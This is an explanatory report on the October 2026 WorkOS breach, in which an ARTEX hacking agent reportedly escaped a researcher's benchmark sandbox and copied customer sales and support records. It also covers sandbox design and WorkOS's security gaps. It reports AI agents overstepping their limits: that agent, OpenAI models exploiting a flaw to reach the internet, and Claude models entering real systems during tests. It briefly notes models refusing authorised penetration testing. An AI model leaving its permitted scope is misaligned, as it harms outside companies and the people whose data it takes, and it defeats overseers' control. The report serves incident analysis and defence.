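# The WorkOS breach of October 2026 and the ARTEX agent that reportedly escaped a test

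## WorkOS, ARTEX and how AI hacking agents are tested

In late October 2026 an AI agent copied customer records from an internal sales tool at WorkOS, a US company that sells sign-in software to other software makers. The agent ran on ARTEX, an open-source hacking tool that had appeared in July. On 6 November WorkOS reported in *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) that a security researcher had been running benchmark tests when the agent left its isolated test environment, and that its contact with WorkOS was "unintended". This account of the escape comes from the researcher, whom WorkOS has not named, and the public has it only through WorkOS. Neither had explained how the agent got out by 8 November, when the news site Bot Mutiny covered the case in *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026).

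### What WorkOS sells

WorkOS sells ready-made features that software companies need to serve large customers. Suppose a small firm makes a calendar app that people sign up for individually with an email address and a password, and then a bank wants it for 20,000 employees. The bank's IT department will want staff to sign in with their existing work accounts (single sign-on) and to lose access on the day they leave, which requires a live link to the bank's staff directory. It will also want control over who can see what, and a log of who did what. Instead of spending months building these features, the firm can buy them from WorkOS and use them through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests to an application.

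Michael Grinich founded the company in 2019 on the idea that young software firms lose large customers because they lack these features, according to WorkOS's *Enabling equal access to the enterprise market*. The summary of the research firm Sacra's interview with him, *Michael Grinich, CEO of WorkOS, on AI startups getting enterprise-ready at launch*, describes a trial period in 2023 and 2024 when big companies relaxed their security rules to try AI tools. After that, IT departments began to insist on the usual controls, and AI start-ups without them risked losing customers at renewal. Grinich recalled people at Anthropic telling him that in their first year they had sold to very large companies without offering single sign-on.

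The breach drew notice largely because of WorkOS's customers. Grinich (2026), in *WorkOS raises $100M Series C, hits $2B valuation*, named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Perplexity, Cursor, Replit and Vercel among them, and cited thousands of customers and billions of API requests a month. BleepingComputer, a security news site whose report Bot Mutiny summarised, found a figure of at least 3,000 companies on the WorkOS website. Attackers have reason to target such a supplier because controlling its sign-in service might let them into the products that depend on it.

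No one has reported that happening here. WorkOS wrote in its first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), that it had no evidence of access to its production services or to the data in its applications. The agent reached sales and support records, many of them from the company's customer relationship management (CRM) system, the database where it keeps sales contacts and account histories. These records don't give access to other systems by themselves, but WorkOS warned that contact details and parts of past conversations can make a fraudulent request look real.

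The breach was also somewhat embarrassing for WorkOS, whose business is checking credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that prove the right to use a system. Its own sales tool accepted a credential that the company later described as weak and predictable. In his March funding announcement, Grinich had written that software would soon act inside organisations without people operating it directly, and that every action would still need to be "authenticated, authorized, and auditable".

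On 30 October, the day WorkOS noticed the copying, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), which gives guidance on defending against ARTEX and similar tools. Within days, two other technology companies, Northflank and Trigger.dev, had also disclosed breaches. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported all three together. For most of that week, the WorkOS breach looked like another deliberate attack.

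### Agents, models and frameworks

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot open a network connection or log in to anything. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, which chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. The software that connects them, called the framework, gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The framework repeats a basic loop. It sends the model the goal, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model produces the next action, and the framework carries it out and adds the result to the record.

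ARTEX is a framework of this kind for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The operator, the person or organisation that starts the agent, sets a goal. AI agents then plan and carry out the steps, according to *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026). A planner agent picks the next step, worker agents carry it out, and all of them read from and add to a shared store of facts and findings. *What Is ARTEX?* (Digital Matters, 2026), an explainer that draws on a Microsoft report, adds that the framework can use any AI model.

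The phrase "an ARTEX agent" identifies the framework but not the model inside it or the instructions it was given. The same framework could run a cheap model or one of the strongest available, with careful or careless instructions. As Bot Mutiny pointed out, WorkOS did not specify in its update which model and configuration drove the agent that reached its sales tool.

Researchers have tried to measure how much difference the model and the framework each make. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) put ten human professionals and a range of agents on the computer science networks of a large university, about 8,000 machines, and scored the weaknesses each found by difficulty and severity. Their own framework, ARTEMIS, is a different tool from ARTEX despite the similar name. With OpenAI's GPT-5 model, ARTEMIS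 outscored five of the ten humans. The same model outscored two in Codex, OpenAI's coding framework, and in a third framework, CyAgent, it came last of everyone who scored at all. Changing the models within ARTEMIS mattered at least as much. A mixture of models from three companies raised its score from 53 to 95, behind only the best human. These were 2025 models and there were very few runs, so the exact gaps don't mean much now, but the results suggest that an agent's performance depends on both its model and its framework.

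### Penetration tests and benchmark evaluations

Permission separates a penetration test from a crime. The owner's permission covers only an agreed scope, which lists the systems the tester may touch and what the tester may do to them. Even a test that stays within scope can do harm. According to Lin and colleagues, a broad network scan can slow down services that people rely on, some techniques can alter or delete data, and a successful break-in may expose confidential files to the tester.

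A benchmark evaluation is a standard set of tasks for measuring what a model or agent can do. In hacking benchmarks, the tasks include answering written questions, finding the flaw in a piece of code, reproducing an attack on a publicly known weakness, and breaking into a small purpose-built system to retrieve a hidden string of text. Because the tasks stay the same, researchers can compare this month's model with last month's, which is hard to do with one-off tests of real companies.

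In an invented example, a researcher sets up four computers to imitate the office of a bakery chain, with a website, a mail server, a staff directory and an accounts database. In the accounts database she leaves a file containing one random word. She gives the agent the website's address and tells it to return the word. The agent examines the website, finds an old staff login that nobody cancelled, reads the directory and works out which machine holds the accounts. If it returns the word within two hours, it scores a point. She then resets the machines and repeats the test with a different model.

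The exercise is harmless as long as the four computers can reach only each other. This setup is a sandbox, a test environment meant to keep a program's actions from reaching outside systems. But suppose she has left an internet connection so that the agent can look up software manuals. Suppose also that the bakery's directory mentions a payroll supplier, and that a real firm has the same name she made up for it. The agent, still looking for the word, finds the real firm's login page, which has nothing on it to show that it is outside the test.

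The bakery example is not a reconstruction of the WorkOS case, where the cause is unknown. Here, "escape" covers any case in which a test agent's actions reach systems outside the test, whatever the cause. The word can mislead because it suggests that the agent defeated a working barrier. That might happen, but in the bakery example there was no barrier on the route the agent took.

### Why anyone runs such tests

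Criminals and state-backed groups already use AI agents for intrusions, so developers want to know how much a model could help attackers before they release it. Lin and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all give cyberattacks a prominent place in their safety policies. Developers need to measure this risk to apply those policies.

A more immediate use for the same agents is to help defenders test their own systems. Human penetration testers are expensive, so most systems are rarely tested. In the university study, some versions of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour to run, against $60 for a professional, and could follow several leads at once. They also raised more false alarms and struggled with graphical interfaces. Bot Mutiny reported that WorkOS began regularly testing its own internet-facing systems with ARTEX on 3 November, the day after it first disclosed the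 breach.

The safest tests tend to be the least informative. Puzzles leave out most of what makes a real network hard to attack, such as its size, clutter and users. Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5 in two frameworks, ARTEMIS and CyAgent. On Cybench, a widely used set of puzzles, it solved 48.6% of the tasks in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference they attributed to chance. On the live network, the same two combinations had very different results. Anyone relying on the puzzles alone would have concluded that the framework hardly mattered. Researchers therefore have good reason to make tests more realistic, and one way is to connect them to more of the real world.

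### A boundary outside the agent

Operators can and should instruct the agent to stay inside the test. But an instruction works only if the model interprets it correctly at every one of perhaps thousands of steps, and several things make it risky to rely on that with an agent built to attack.

The operator of a hacking agent specifies a result and leaves the method open, because finding a method is the skill under test. A good agent keeps looking for a way round whatever blocks it, and within the task, the limits of the test are another obstacle. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, discussed a different 2026 case with Scientific American, in which an OpenAI agent broke into another company's systems. He said an instruction meant as "just solve this task" had turned into "something that was clearly unintended". He did not think the agent had developed malicious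 goals, but he thought hacking another company was plainly among the forbidden ways to finish the task.

Benchmarks are supposed to make fake companies look real, so an agent may be unable to tell them from real ones. If it has correctly learned that the companies in its tests are usually fake, it has some reason to assume the next one is too. Four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models entered real outside systems began with misconfigured evaluations, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Discloses Fourth AI Hacking Incident Involving Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). Better judgement in the model would help, but the model still can't know whether a company is real if the test setup conceals it.

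A model's caution also does not reliably carry over from one framework to another. In the university study, models running in two of the frameworks, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused outright to attack the network, so those frameworks found nothing. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models and met no refusals. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the framework and how it phrased its instructions. The refusals in that study hindered authorised work, but a researcher might rely on a model to refuse an improper target, and another person's framework could remove that safeguard without the researcher noticing.

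The remaining safeguard is a boundary that holds whatever the model produces. The simplest is a network with no route out, or one that allows traffic only to a short list of approved addresses. Another is a person who can stop the agent. The university study needed human supervision because its agents were deliberately run on a live network. A member of the research team watched each agent at all times and could end the session. Someone from the university's IT department also monitored the network, and no agent left the agreed scope.

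People make mistakes when they configure a closed network, and an agent that is good at finding mistakes may find those too. Human monitoring is hard to scale. One attentive person can follow one agent through a working day, but a benchmark may involve hundreds of runs, many of them in parallel and overnight, and an agent can send many requests in the time a person takes to read one line of a log. A careful operator would probably use both safeguards, with the model's own restraint as a third layer. Neither the company nor the researcher has made public which of these the researcher had in place in the WorkOS case.

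## What happened at WorkOS, and what data was taken

### 25 October to 2 November

The internal tool the agent reached lets WorkOS's sales and customer-facing staff look up and manage customer accounts. It combines data from the CRM, the customer support system and the systems staff use to talk with customers, so a program that could query it could see material from all of them.

The first access that WorkOS has confirmed came through the tool's API on Sunday 25 October, a date the company gave in its second bulletin. By calling this the first "confirmed" access, WorkOS left some room for earlier visits that the investigators could not establish. It has not described what the agent did between then and Friday 30 October, when the agent retrieved records in bulk.

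WorkOS noticed the bulk retrieval only after it had ended. An employee saw unusually heavy use of one of the connected systems. Staff traced a surge of CRM queries to the tool and then removed public access to it.

On 30 and 31 October, WorkOS secured the tool's sign-in check and revoked or replaced the credentials for the services connected to it. This is a normal precaution, because an intruder who gets into a tool that fetches data from other systems may also find its credentials for those systems. WorkOS also cut off internet access to every tool it had built for internal use, which Bot Mutiny dates to 31 October.

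WorkOS published its first bulletin on Monday 2 November, three days after the discovery, and began notifying customers the same day. By then it had hired an independent forensics firm and was still reviewing the records to work out how the breach affected each organisation.

### The first bulletin and the early press reports

In its first bulletin, WorkOS did not say who was responsible. It wrote that its investigation had found an "AI-assisted offensive security framework", which someone had used to automate reconnaissance (finding out what systems a target has and how they respond) and attempts to break in. WorkOS did not name ARTEX in the text, but under the heading "The rise of agentic attacks" it linked to three reports about ARTEX, by Google and the security companies Wiz and CrowdStrike.

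WorkOS never wrote that the intruder was malicious. But anyone who followed the links would have read about China-linked groups using the same kind of tool to break into companies and governments, and would naturally have assumed WorkOS was another victim.

On 4 November, Antipov (2026) told Russian readers that hackers had broken into WorkOS. His article was titled *Компания, которая охраняет вход для OpenAI и Anthropic, сама пустила хакера* (roughly, "The company that guards the door for OpenAI and Anthropic let a hacker in itself"). He reported that Michael Grinich, WorkOS's chief executive, had confirmed the use of ARTEX and pointed to identifying labels in the agent's requests. Antipov also mentioned VAPOR PANDA, a China-linked group that CrowdStrike had just described using ARTEX on a large scale, but added that no evidence tied the group to this breach.

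Arghire's report in SecurityWeek, a trade publication, came out the same day. Its summary described hackers harvesting AI access tokens and automating attacks with AI-assisted tools, and its headline listed WorkOS among the "hacks".

Both reports identified the tool correctly. They inferred the purpose from who else had been using it, which was reasonable given what WorkOS had published by then.

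### The researcher comes forward

After the first bulletin appeared, a security researcher contacted WorkOS and accepted responsibility. Between 3 and 5 November the researcher supplied details of the agent's requests, their times, and other traces of the activity. WorkOS's security team and the forensics firm compared these with the company's own logs and concluded that the claim was genuine. Such a comparison can show whose agent it was, but it is much weaker evidence of what the researcher intended. The researcher also told WorkOS that they had deleted all the data and shared it with nobody.

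On 6 November WorkOS wrote in its second bulletin that the breach "wasn't the work of an actor with malicious intent". It now described the unknown party from its first bulletin as a researcher running benchmark tests, and named ARTEX as the framework.

In its second bulletin, WorkOS also said the intrusion began on 25 October. In the first, it had mentioned only 30 October, the day it discovered the access, so a customer could have thought the intrusion lasted a single day.

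WorkOS also became more definite about the limits of the breach. On 2 November it said it had "no evidence" of access to its production services or application data, and that its "current analysis" indicated that only CRM and support data were affected. Four days later it concluded that the incident had affected only data in its sales and support systems, and said the forensics firm had validated this. It also reported that some of the exposed support messages contained the email addresses of end users, the people who use its customers' products.

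Press accounts changed the same day, when BleepingComputer covered the update as a story about a "runaway" hacking agent. On 9 November Zorz wrote in Help Net Security that WorkOS had "confirmed" that a researcher's agent had breached the sales tool. Bot Mutiny had been more careful a day earlier, attributing the account of the escape to the researcher, "as relayed by WorkOS". That wording fits the evidence better, since WorkOS's logs would not show how the agent had left a test environment on somebody else's computers.

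Even after the new explanation, reports still discussed the breach alongside other ARTEX attacks. Zorz opened with it in an article about how quickly attackers had adopted ARTEX. Bot Mutiny included it in a series of ARTEX intrusions that also hit South Korean banks, but noted that the operator had reportedly never meant to target WorkOS.

### What the records contained

WorkOS listed the same four kinds of data in both bulletins:

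- **Business contact details:** names, email addresses, phone numbers, job titles and employers, all from the CRM.
- **Account and relationship information:** the history of customers' accounts and of WorkOS's sales dealings with them.
- **Customer communications:** summaries and excerpts from sales calls, support discussions and conversations on Slack, a workplace chat service.
- **Operational metadata:** information about customers' use of WorkOS products, and whether their sign-in connections and staff directories were working properly.

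The first bulletin listed this information as what the tool gave access to. In the second, WorkOS called it the information "exposed". Neither list shows what the agent copied, and the agent may have taken much more of one kind of data than another.

The end-user email addresses belong to different people from the business contacts. In the earlier example of a calendar app that sells to a bank, WorkOS's customer is the calendar company, and an end user is a bank employee who uses the calendar. If she can't sign in, the calendar company might send her address to WorkOS and ask for help, though she has probably never heard of WorkOS. WorkOS wrote that only a "limited number" of support communications contained such addresses, but did not give the number.

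A breach of the live services that handle customers' sign-ins would have been more dangerous, but WorkOS reported that those were untouched. "Application data" presumably covers what those services store for customers, such as the bank's staff directory. The sales tool held only descriptions of customers' connections, such as whether one was working, and WorkOS has reported no sign that the agent could use or alter the connections themselves.

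### What such records are worth to a fraudster

Stolen business contact details can be useful to attackers, even though many people publish their own job title and employer. Workday, which makes personnel software and has more than 11,000 business customers, had a similar breach in 2025 and reported the loss of names, email addresses and phone numbers. TechInformed's *Workday breach tied to Salesforce linked cyber campaign* reports that the company found no indication that anyone had reached its customers' own data, but warned that the stolen details could help with phishing or impersonation.

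The Workday breach had itself begun with attackers posing as personnel staff and persuading someone to give them access to a CRM run by another company, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond Workday* (2025). The Alliance, an industry body, thought the damage seemed minimal on its own but was more worried about the pattern of attackers using persuasion against one online business service after another.

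The WorkOS records contain more than names and addresses. Account histories and excerpts from conversations would let a fraudster write to one person about something that really happened to her, instead of sending everyone the same message and hoping that somebody responds. For example, an IT manager might have asked WorkOS in September for help with a staff directory that had stopped updating. In November, she could get an email that mentions the fault and the colleague who reported it, and asks her to sign in to approve a permanent repair. Nothing in the content would look wrong. Because WorkOS sells sign-in software, its contacts are also likely to include people who manage sign-in for their employers, and a fraudster could do more with their accounts than with most.

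WorkOS addressed this risk in its first bulletin by advising customers to verify unexpected requests "even when a message references a real colleague or support conversation". That means checking through a separate route, such as by phoning a number already on file. Antipov also considered targeted phishing the main danger to customers.

Support messages can contain sensitive information. In 2025, after a breach at one of Cloudflare's suppliers, an outsider got into the database that the internet infrastructure company used for customer support. Cloudflare (2025) said in *The impact of the Salesloft Drift breach on Cloudflare and our customers* that most of the data was contact information and basic case details. But some support exchanges could reveal how a customer had configured its systems, or contain access tokens. WorkOS did not list passwords or tokens among the exposed data, but a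 customer that remembers sending one in a support message would still be wise to replace it.

Criminals also use stolen sales records for extortion. In 2026 attackers stole data through Klue, whose software connects to its customers' sales databases. SecurityWeek reported that a group called Icarus then listed several organisations on its leak site, where such groups name their victims and threaten to publish the data. Such suppliers attract attackers because breaking into one can open the way to many organisations at once, according to *Klue supply chain attack*, a notice from Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team. WorkOS is in a similar position because it has notes on many technology companies in one tool.

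Most of these dangers would not arise if the researcher was the only person to obtain the records and has deleted every copy. WorkOS reported no misuse. But the only evidence of the deletion is the researcher's word, and the use of an AI agent makes it harder to be sure where all the copies are. The framework passes results back to the model, so if the model ran on another company's servers, some customer records may have gone through them, and that company may have kept a log. Neither WorkOS nor the researcher has said publicly whether this happened.

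### How many customers were affected

WorkOS did not say in either bulletin how many customers were affected or how many records were copied. On 2 November it was still reviewing the records, and on 6 November it listed only the kinds of data involved. "In bulk" could mean a few hundred records or nearly everything the tool could reach.

WorkOS reports at least 3,000 customers on its website, but the number of organisations with a contact in the copied data could be lower or higher. Some customers may have had nothing copied, while a CRM usually also holds details of companies that the sales staff approached but that never bought anything. Press reports named OpenAI, Anthropic and other well-known companies because they use WorkOS, but WorkOS has not identified any of them as affected.

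Outsiders could roughly gauge the scale of the Klue breach because affected companies disclosed it themselves. SecurityWeek listed HackerOne, Huntress, Recorded Future, Snyk and Tanium among those that did so in one week, and LastPass, 8×8 and Pendo among those in the next. LastPass, which makes a password manager, assured customers that their stored passwords were safe.

WorkOS promised to contact affected customers directly, and such notices can stay private. Bot Mutiny's 8 November account includes no customer statements and says WorkOS had not disclosed whether any customer had reported misuse of the data.

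## The four weaknesses that let the agent in

### The internal tool

The internal tool let WorkOS's staff look up a customer in one place instead of several. A salesperson preparing for a call could see the account's history, its support questions and its recent conversations with colleagues. Software like this usually holds its own credentials for each system behind it, and shows what it fetches to anyone who has signed in to the tool. An intruder who gets into the tool can therefore bypass the CRM's own sign-in process, however strong it is. WorkOS has not published the tool's design, but it replaced the credentials for the connected services after the breach, which fits this pattern.

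The tool ran on what WorkOS called a "legacy" platform for internal tools. The company had already moved most of its internal software to a newer platform with stronger baseline controls, which are protections that every application there gets by default. It had not yet moved this tool, so the tool lacked those controls. WorkOS did not explain the delay, but companies often leave such tools until late in a migration because they work well enough and customers don't see them. Bot Mutiny reported on 8 November that WorkOS was still moving its remaining internal applications.

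WorkOS listed four gaps in the tool's protections. The forensics firm validated WorkOS's findings about who was responsible and what data was affected, but WorkOS did not mention the firm in its account of the causes. There is little reason to doubt that account, since it is unflattering to WorkOS, but outsiders cannot check it.

### An API open to the internet

Companies normally put internal tools behind a network restriction. The tool accepts connections only from the company's own network or from staff who have first connected to that network securely, so outsiders can't even try a password.

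WorkOS's tool should have worked this way, but its access rules were too permissive and left the API reachable from the internet. In WorkOS's words, "anyone who found the API could send requests to it." This can happen when developers protect the pages that staff look at but forget the API that supplies those pages with data, though WorkOS did not say whether that happened here. Its account of the causes also does not include the date the API became reachable.

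WorkOS later cut off internet access to all its internal tools at the edge of its network, where outside traffic comes in. A block there covers every tool, even one with faulty settings of its own, so it also protects the applications that have not yet moved.

### A development credential in production

When programmers work on a tool, they usually run a private copy on their own computers, often filled with made-up customer data. They may give this copy a simple password that the whole team can remember, because it holds nothing worth stealing. The live version, known as production, holds the real data and should reject that password. Companies can store the two versions' credentials separately and automatically block any release that contains a development credential.

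WorkOS's live API accepted a credential intended for development. The credential did not meet the company's own security requirements, and WorkOS acknowledged that its controls had not kept the credential out of production. Because the credential was predictable, the agent could sign in once it had found the API. WorkOS did not say how many attempts this took.

WorkOS removed this way of signing in on 30 and 31 October. According to Bot Mutiny, the company was still adding controls on 8 November to keep development credentials out of production. Those controls matter more in the long run, because the same mistake could happen with another tool.

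The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice of 5 December, recommends replacing permanent credentials for software with short-lived ones that permit only a specific task. ("Super intelligence" here means what most people call AI.) A leaked credential that expired within the hour, or that let a program look up only one named account, would have been less useful for copying records in bulk.

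### No limit on the rate of requests

A rate limit caps how many requests one user or program can make in a given time. It lets staff work normally but slows down anyone trying to copy a whole database.

Even a fairly generous rate limit can greatly slow an agent that is copying records. WorkOS has not published the real figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a tool holds 40,000 records and an agent can fetch 50 a second. With no limit, the agent copies them all in about 13 minutes. If the API allows 60 requests a minute, with one record per request, the copying takes about 11 hours. With a limit of 500 requests a day, which would be plenty for most salespeople, it takes 80 days.

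WorkOS's API had no rate limit, and on 30 October the agent extracted records through rapid requests. A cap on failed sign-ins, a related safeguard, slows password guessing but helps less when the password is among the first an attacker would try.

WorkOS wrote that it had outlined remedies for all four gaps. Bot Mutiny's summary of the remedies does not mention rate limits separately, but rate limits may come with the newer platform.

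### Five days without an alarm

Monitoring software checks system activity logs and alerts staff to anything suspicious, such as a sign-in from an unfamiliar address or an account that suddenly fetches hundreds of times more data than usual. At WorkOS, no automatic alert caught the agent's first access on 25 October or its bulk retrieval five days later.

The copying was over by the time an employee noticed, so closing the tool could only prevent further copying.

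WorkOS later matched its logs against the researcher's evidence, so it had some records of the activity. At least part of the problem was that nothing alerted anyone to them in time. The traffic may not have been hard to recognise if the agent's requests carried labels identifying ARTEX, as Antipov reported. According to Bot Mutiny, WorkOS was still adding alerts for unusual access patterns on 8 November.

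The delay between first access and bulk retrieval gave WorkOS an unusually good chance to respond, because an alert on 25 October would have given staff five days to act. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes ARTEX as generating a lot of conspicuous traffic that may set off alerts, but working so fast that defenders have little time to act on them. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

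### Would these controls have prevented the breach?

WorkOS wrote that with these controls in place, the incident "would have been mitigated or prevented entirely". That is almost certainly true but rather vague, because it covers everything from keeping the agent out to slightly reducing the number of records it took. The four controls would have had quite different effects.

A network restriction would have blocked the agent's route. To reach the tool, the agent would first have had to get into WorkOS's network or take over an employee's access, which would have been much harder than what it did.

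A strong credential would probably have been enough to keep the agent out too, though I would be less sure if the API had stayed open to the internet. The agent was built to find faults, and it could have kept sending requests to look for another one, such as a part of the API that did not check credentials properly. WorkOS has not reported any such fault.

A rate limit would have slowed the copying, which would have reduced the loss and given staff more time to notice, but it would not have kept the agent out. The size of the reduction would have depended on where WorkOS set the limit and how long the agent kept going.

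A monitoring alert on 25 October could not have undone the first access, but staff could have closed the tool before the bulk retrieval and prevented most of the damage. By 30 October, records were already leaving quickly, and an alert to a person might have come too late to save much. For this reason, the FBI recommends that systems automatically revoke compromised credentials and isolate affected machines, and that staff review the decision afterwards.

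Either of the first two controls alone would probably have prevented this breach, while the other two would have limited it. Companies use several layers of protection so that if one fails, another may still work. That works best when the layers fail for different reasons. Here, all four were missing from the same tool, and WorkOS traced the lack of platform safeguards to a single unfinished migration. It did not specify which of the four the newer platform would have supplied.

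### How much skill the breach required

According to WorkOS, the agent found the API, signed in with a predictable credential and requested records quickly. Attackers had automated all of these steps long before there were AI agents. Scanners search the internet for systems that respond, other programs try common passwords, and a simple script can copy records once it has access. A competent person could probably have done it all by hand.

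Defenders also use scanners. According to the training organisation SANS, the US cybersecurity agency CISA advised organisations to scan for their own exposed systems after attacks in July 2026 targeted more than 100 US water and wastewater systems exposed to the internet. Such a scan might well have found WorkOS's API.

But a basic scanner would probably not have carried out the breach alone. It can report that something responds at an address, but someone then has to work out what the system is, which requests it accepts and which of them return customer records. An agent can do this by reading each response and choosing what to try next. WorkOS singled out this ability in its first bulletin, and argued that AI agents increase the speed and scale of attacks on old weaknesses such as exposed applications and stolen credentials.

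Persistence that takes little effort may matter more than skill against a target like this one. A human attacker interested in WorkOS would be tempted to go straight for the sign-in service and might never try an obscure sales tool, while an agent can try everything it finds. The FBI found that ARTEX is especially good at breaking into peripheral systems that get less security attention than a company's main products. The FBI's examples include sales-support systems and legacy services, and WorkOS's tool was both.

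The FBI also found that ARTEX lets people with very little expertise carry out complex intrusions. Attackers have mostly run it with cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so it evidently doesn't need the most capable models to be useful. The model behind the WorkOS agent is still unknown, but a cheap one could plausibly have carried out the steps that WorkOS described.

The breach may not have been easy. WorkOS described only the route that worked, but its first bulletin referred to "exploitation attempts", in the plural, so the agent may also have tried more difficult things that failed. WorkOS did not explain how the agent found the API, which could have been the hardest part. Nobody outside the investigation knows whether the agent spent the five days before the bulk retrieval working out how to use the tool or was idle for most of them.

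If the opening was so easy to find, it is also a little odd that WorkOS has reported no other intruder. Perhaps the API was exposed only briefly, or its address was hard to guess. Someone else may also have found it without leaving traces that the investigators could confirm. Still, nothing made public so far required an advanced AI.

### WorkOS's own tests with ARTEX

On 3 November WorkOS began regularly testing its own internet-facing systems with ARTEX, as Bot Mutiny and Zorz both reported. ARTEX's developer said the tool was intended for this kind of authorised work.

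Even if a scanner could have found the open API, an AI agent has the advantage of being able to follow one weakness to the next. A scanner might have listed the API as a minor problem in a minor tool, and a separate check might have flagged the development credential as another. An agent that tried one on the other would have shown that together they led to customer records. A month later, the FBI similarly warned that AI-driven attacks rapidly combine several low-level faults, and told organisations to fix those on a path to sensitive data instead of working down a general list of severity. It also recommended automated testing, because conventional penetration tests happen only periodically and measure how well a system withstands attacks at human speed.

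WorkOS blocked outside access to its internal tools on 31 October, so an agent testing from the internet should find none of them. That would confirm that the block works, but WorkOS would learn little about weak credentials or missing rate limits behind it. To find those, it would also have to run tests from inside its network. The tests could check the new alerts too, since the monitoring would still need work if an ARTEX run set off no alarm.

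WorkOS also has to keep its own agent inside the company's systems. These connect to the systems of customers and suppliers who have not agreed to a test, and an agent that exploits weaknesses to move between systems could end up in theirs. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Zorz reported what limits WorkOS has set.

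## How far the account of an accidental escape is supported

In its second bulletin, WorkOS described its own failures in some detail but gave the researcher's account only a few sentences. It reported the escape, the lack of intent and the deletion of the data in the same factual tone as the match with its own logs, although the evidence for those three claims is much weaker.

### What the logs could show

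The researcher's proof was a set of request details, times and other traces to compare with WorkOS's logs. Such logs typically record when each request arrived, where it came from and what was requested. WorkOS had published no details of individual requests. Its first bulletin gave the date of the discovery, the kinds of data involved and the type of tool used. Someone falsely claiming credit for the breach could have guessed that many requests arrived on 30 October, but not the exact second of a request for a particular account. A person whose list of requests matches the logs in that much detail almost certainly has the agent's own records.

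The forensics firm validated the match, but outsiders cannot check this because WorkOS has published neither the matching entries nor the firm's name. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, by contrast, OpenAI named CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research as outside reviewers of its own incident. Still, WorkOS had a strong reason to get the attribution right, because if it had accepted a false confession, the real intruder would still have its customers' records.

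The comparison can't distinguish an accident from a deliberate attack, because someone who had pointed ARTEX at WorkOS on purpose would have the same records.

| Claim | Public evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher's agent made the requests | The researcher's records match WorkOS's logs; an outside firm validated the match | Strong |
| The breach affected only sales and support data | WorkOS's investigation, which the outside firm validated | Fairly strong |
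| The researcher was running benchmark tests | The researcher's word | Unverified |
| The agent escaped an isolated environment | The researcher's word | Unverified |
| The researcher did not intend any contact with WorkOS | The researcher's word, with some indirect support | Unverified but plausible |
| The researcher deleted all the data and shared none | The researcher's word | Unverified and hard to verify |

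WorkOS may have seen more than it published, so "unverified" here describes the public record.

Some secondary reports wrongly say that the forensics firm also verified the deletion. The mistake is easy to make from WorkOS's timeline. In the entry for 3–5 November, WorkOS wrote that the firm "validated our attribution" and, in the next sentence, that the researcher "confirmed that they had deleted the data". Here "confirmed" means only that the researcher told WorkOS so, though it can sound like the result of a check. Zorz and Bot Mutiny both correctly attributed the claim to the researcher.

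No firm could fully verify a deletion, because searching the researcher's computer would not rule out a copy elsewhere. A framework like ARTEX adds the results of each action to its log of the run, so a researcher who deleted every customer record may also have deleted evidence of how the agent reached WorkOS. WorkOS did not give the date of the deletion or list what the researcher kept.

### What is not public

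Most of what an outsider would need to judge the researcher's account is missing:

- the researcher's name, and whether they were working alone or for an employer
- the benchmark, including whether the companies in its tasks were invented
- the model that drove the agent, and its configuration
- the goal and instructions that the researcher gave the agent
- the safeguards in place, such as network restrictions, time limits or a person watching
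- how the agent got out
- why it went to WorkOS and not to some other company

The researcher has understandable reasons to stay anonymous, but without a name the public can't check whether this person has published benchmark results before or has a history of testing companies without permission.

Copying customer records in bulk looks like theft, but it could also fit the accidental account, depending on the researcher's benchmark. In many hacking benchmarks the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, and an agent that believed the text was in a customer database might well copy the whole database to search it. The copying would fit the accidental account quite well if the researcher's benchmark worked like that, but less well if it consisted of, say, finding flaws in pieces of code.

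WorkOS's description of the researcher's work as benchmark evaluations "using ARTEX" is ambiguous. It could mean that the researcher was measuring ARTEX itself, perhaps against other frameworks, or using it to compare several language models. In the second case, the runs would have used different models, and WorkOS's "agent" might have been more than one of them. The answer would also determine who could learn most from the incident, since a fault in how ARTEX handles scope affects everyone who runs it, while a model with poor judgement could cause trouble in any framework.

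### What "escape" could mean

The word "escape" can describe at least three quite different events.

In one version of the escape, the researcher has blocked outside traffic, but the agent finds a flaw in the block and gets through. OpenAI's models did this in July, using a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, a contrast that Axios drew in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). If the ARTEX agent did something similar, it was far more capable than WorkOS's description of the break-in suggests. The researcher would look fairly careful, since most people would have thought the block sufficient. Other users of the sandbox would also need to know about the flaw, although the researcher might have good reason to keep quiet until someone had fixed it.

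It is also possible that the barrier was missing or misconfigured. This happened in Anthropic's own tests, where the company told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests. An agent needs no special skill to get through such a gap. Its behaviour may even make some sense, because if it has been told that nothing real is within reach, whatever it reaches is presumably part of the test. The main fault would lie with whoever set up the environment, which might not be the researcher if the benchmark came ready-made.

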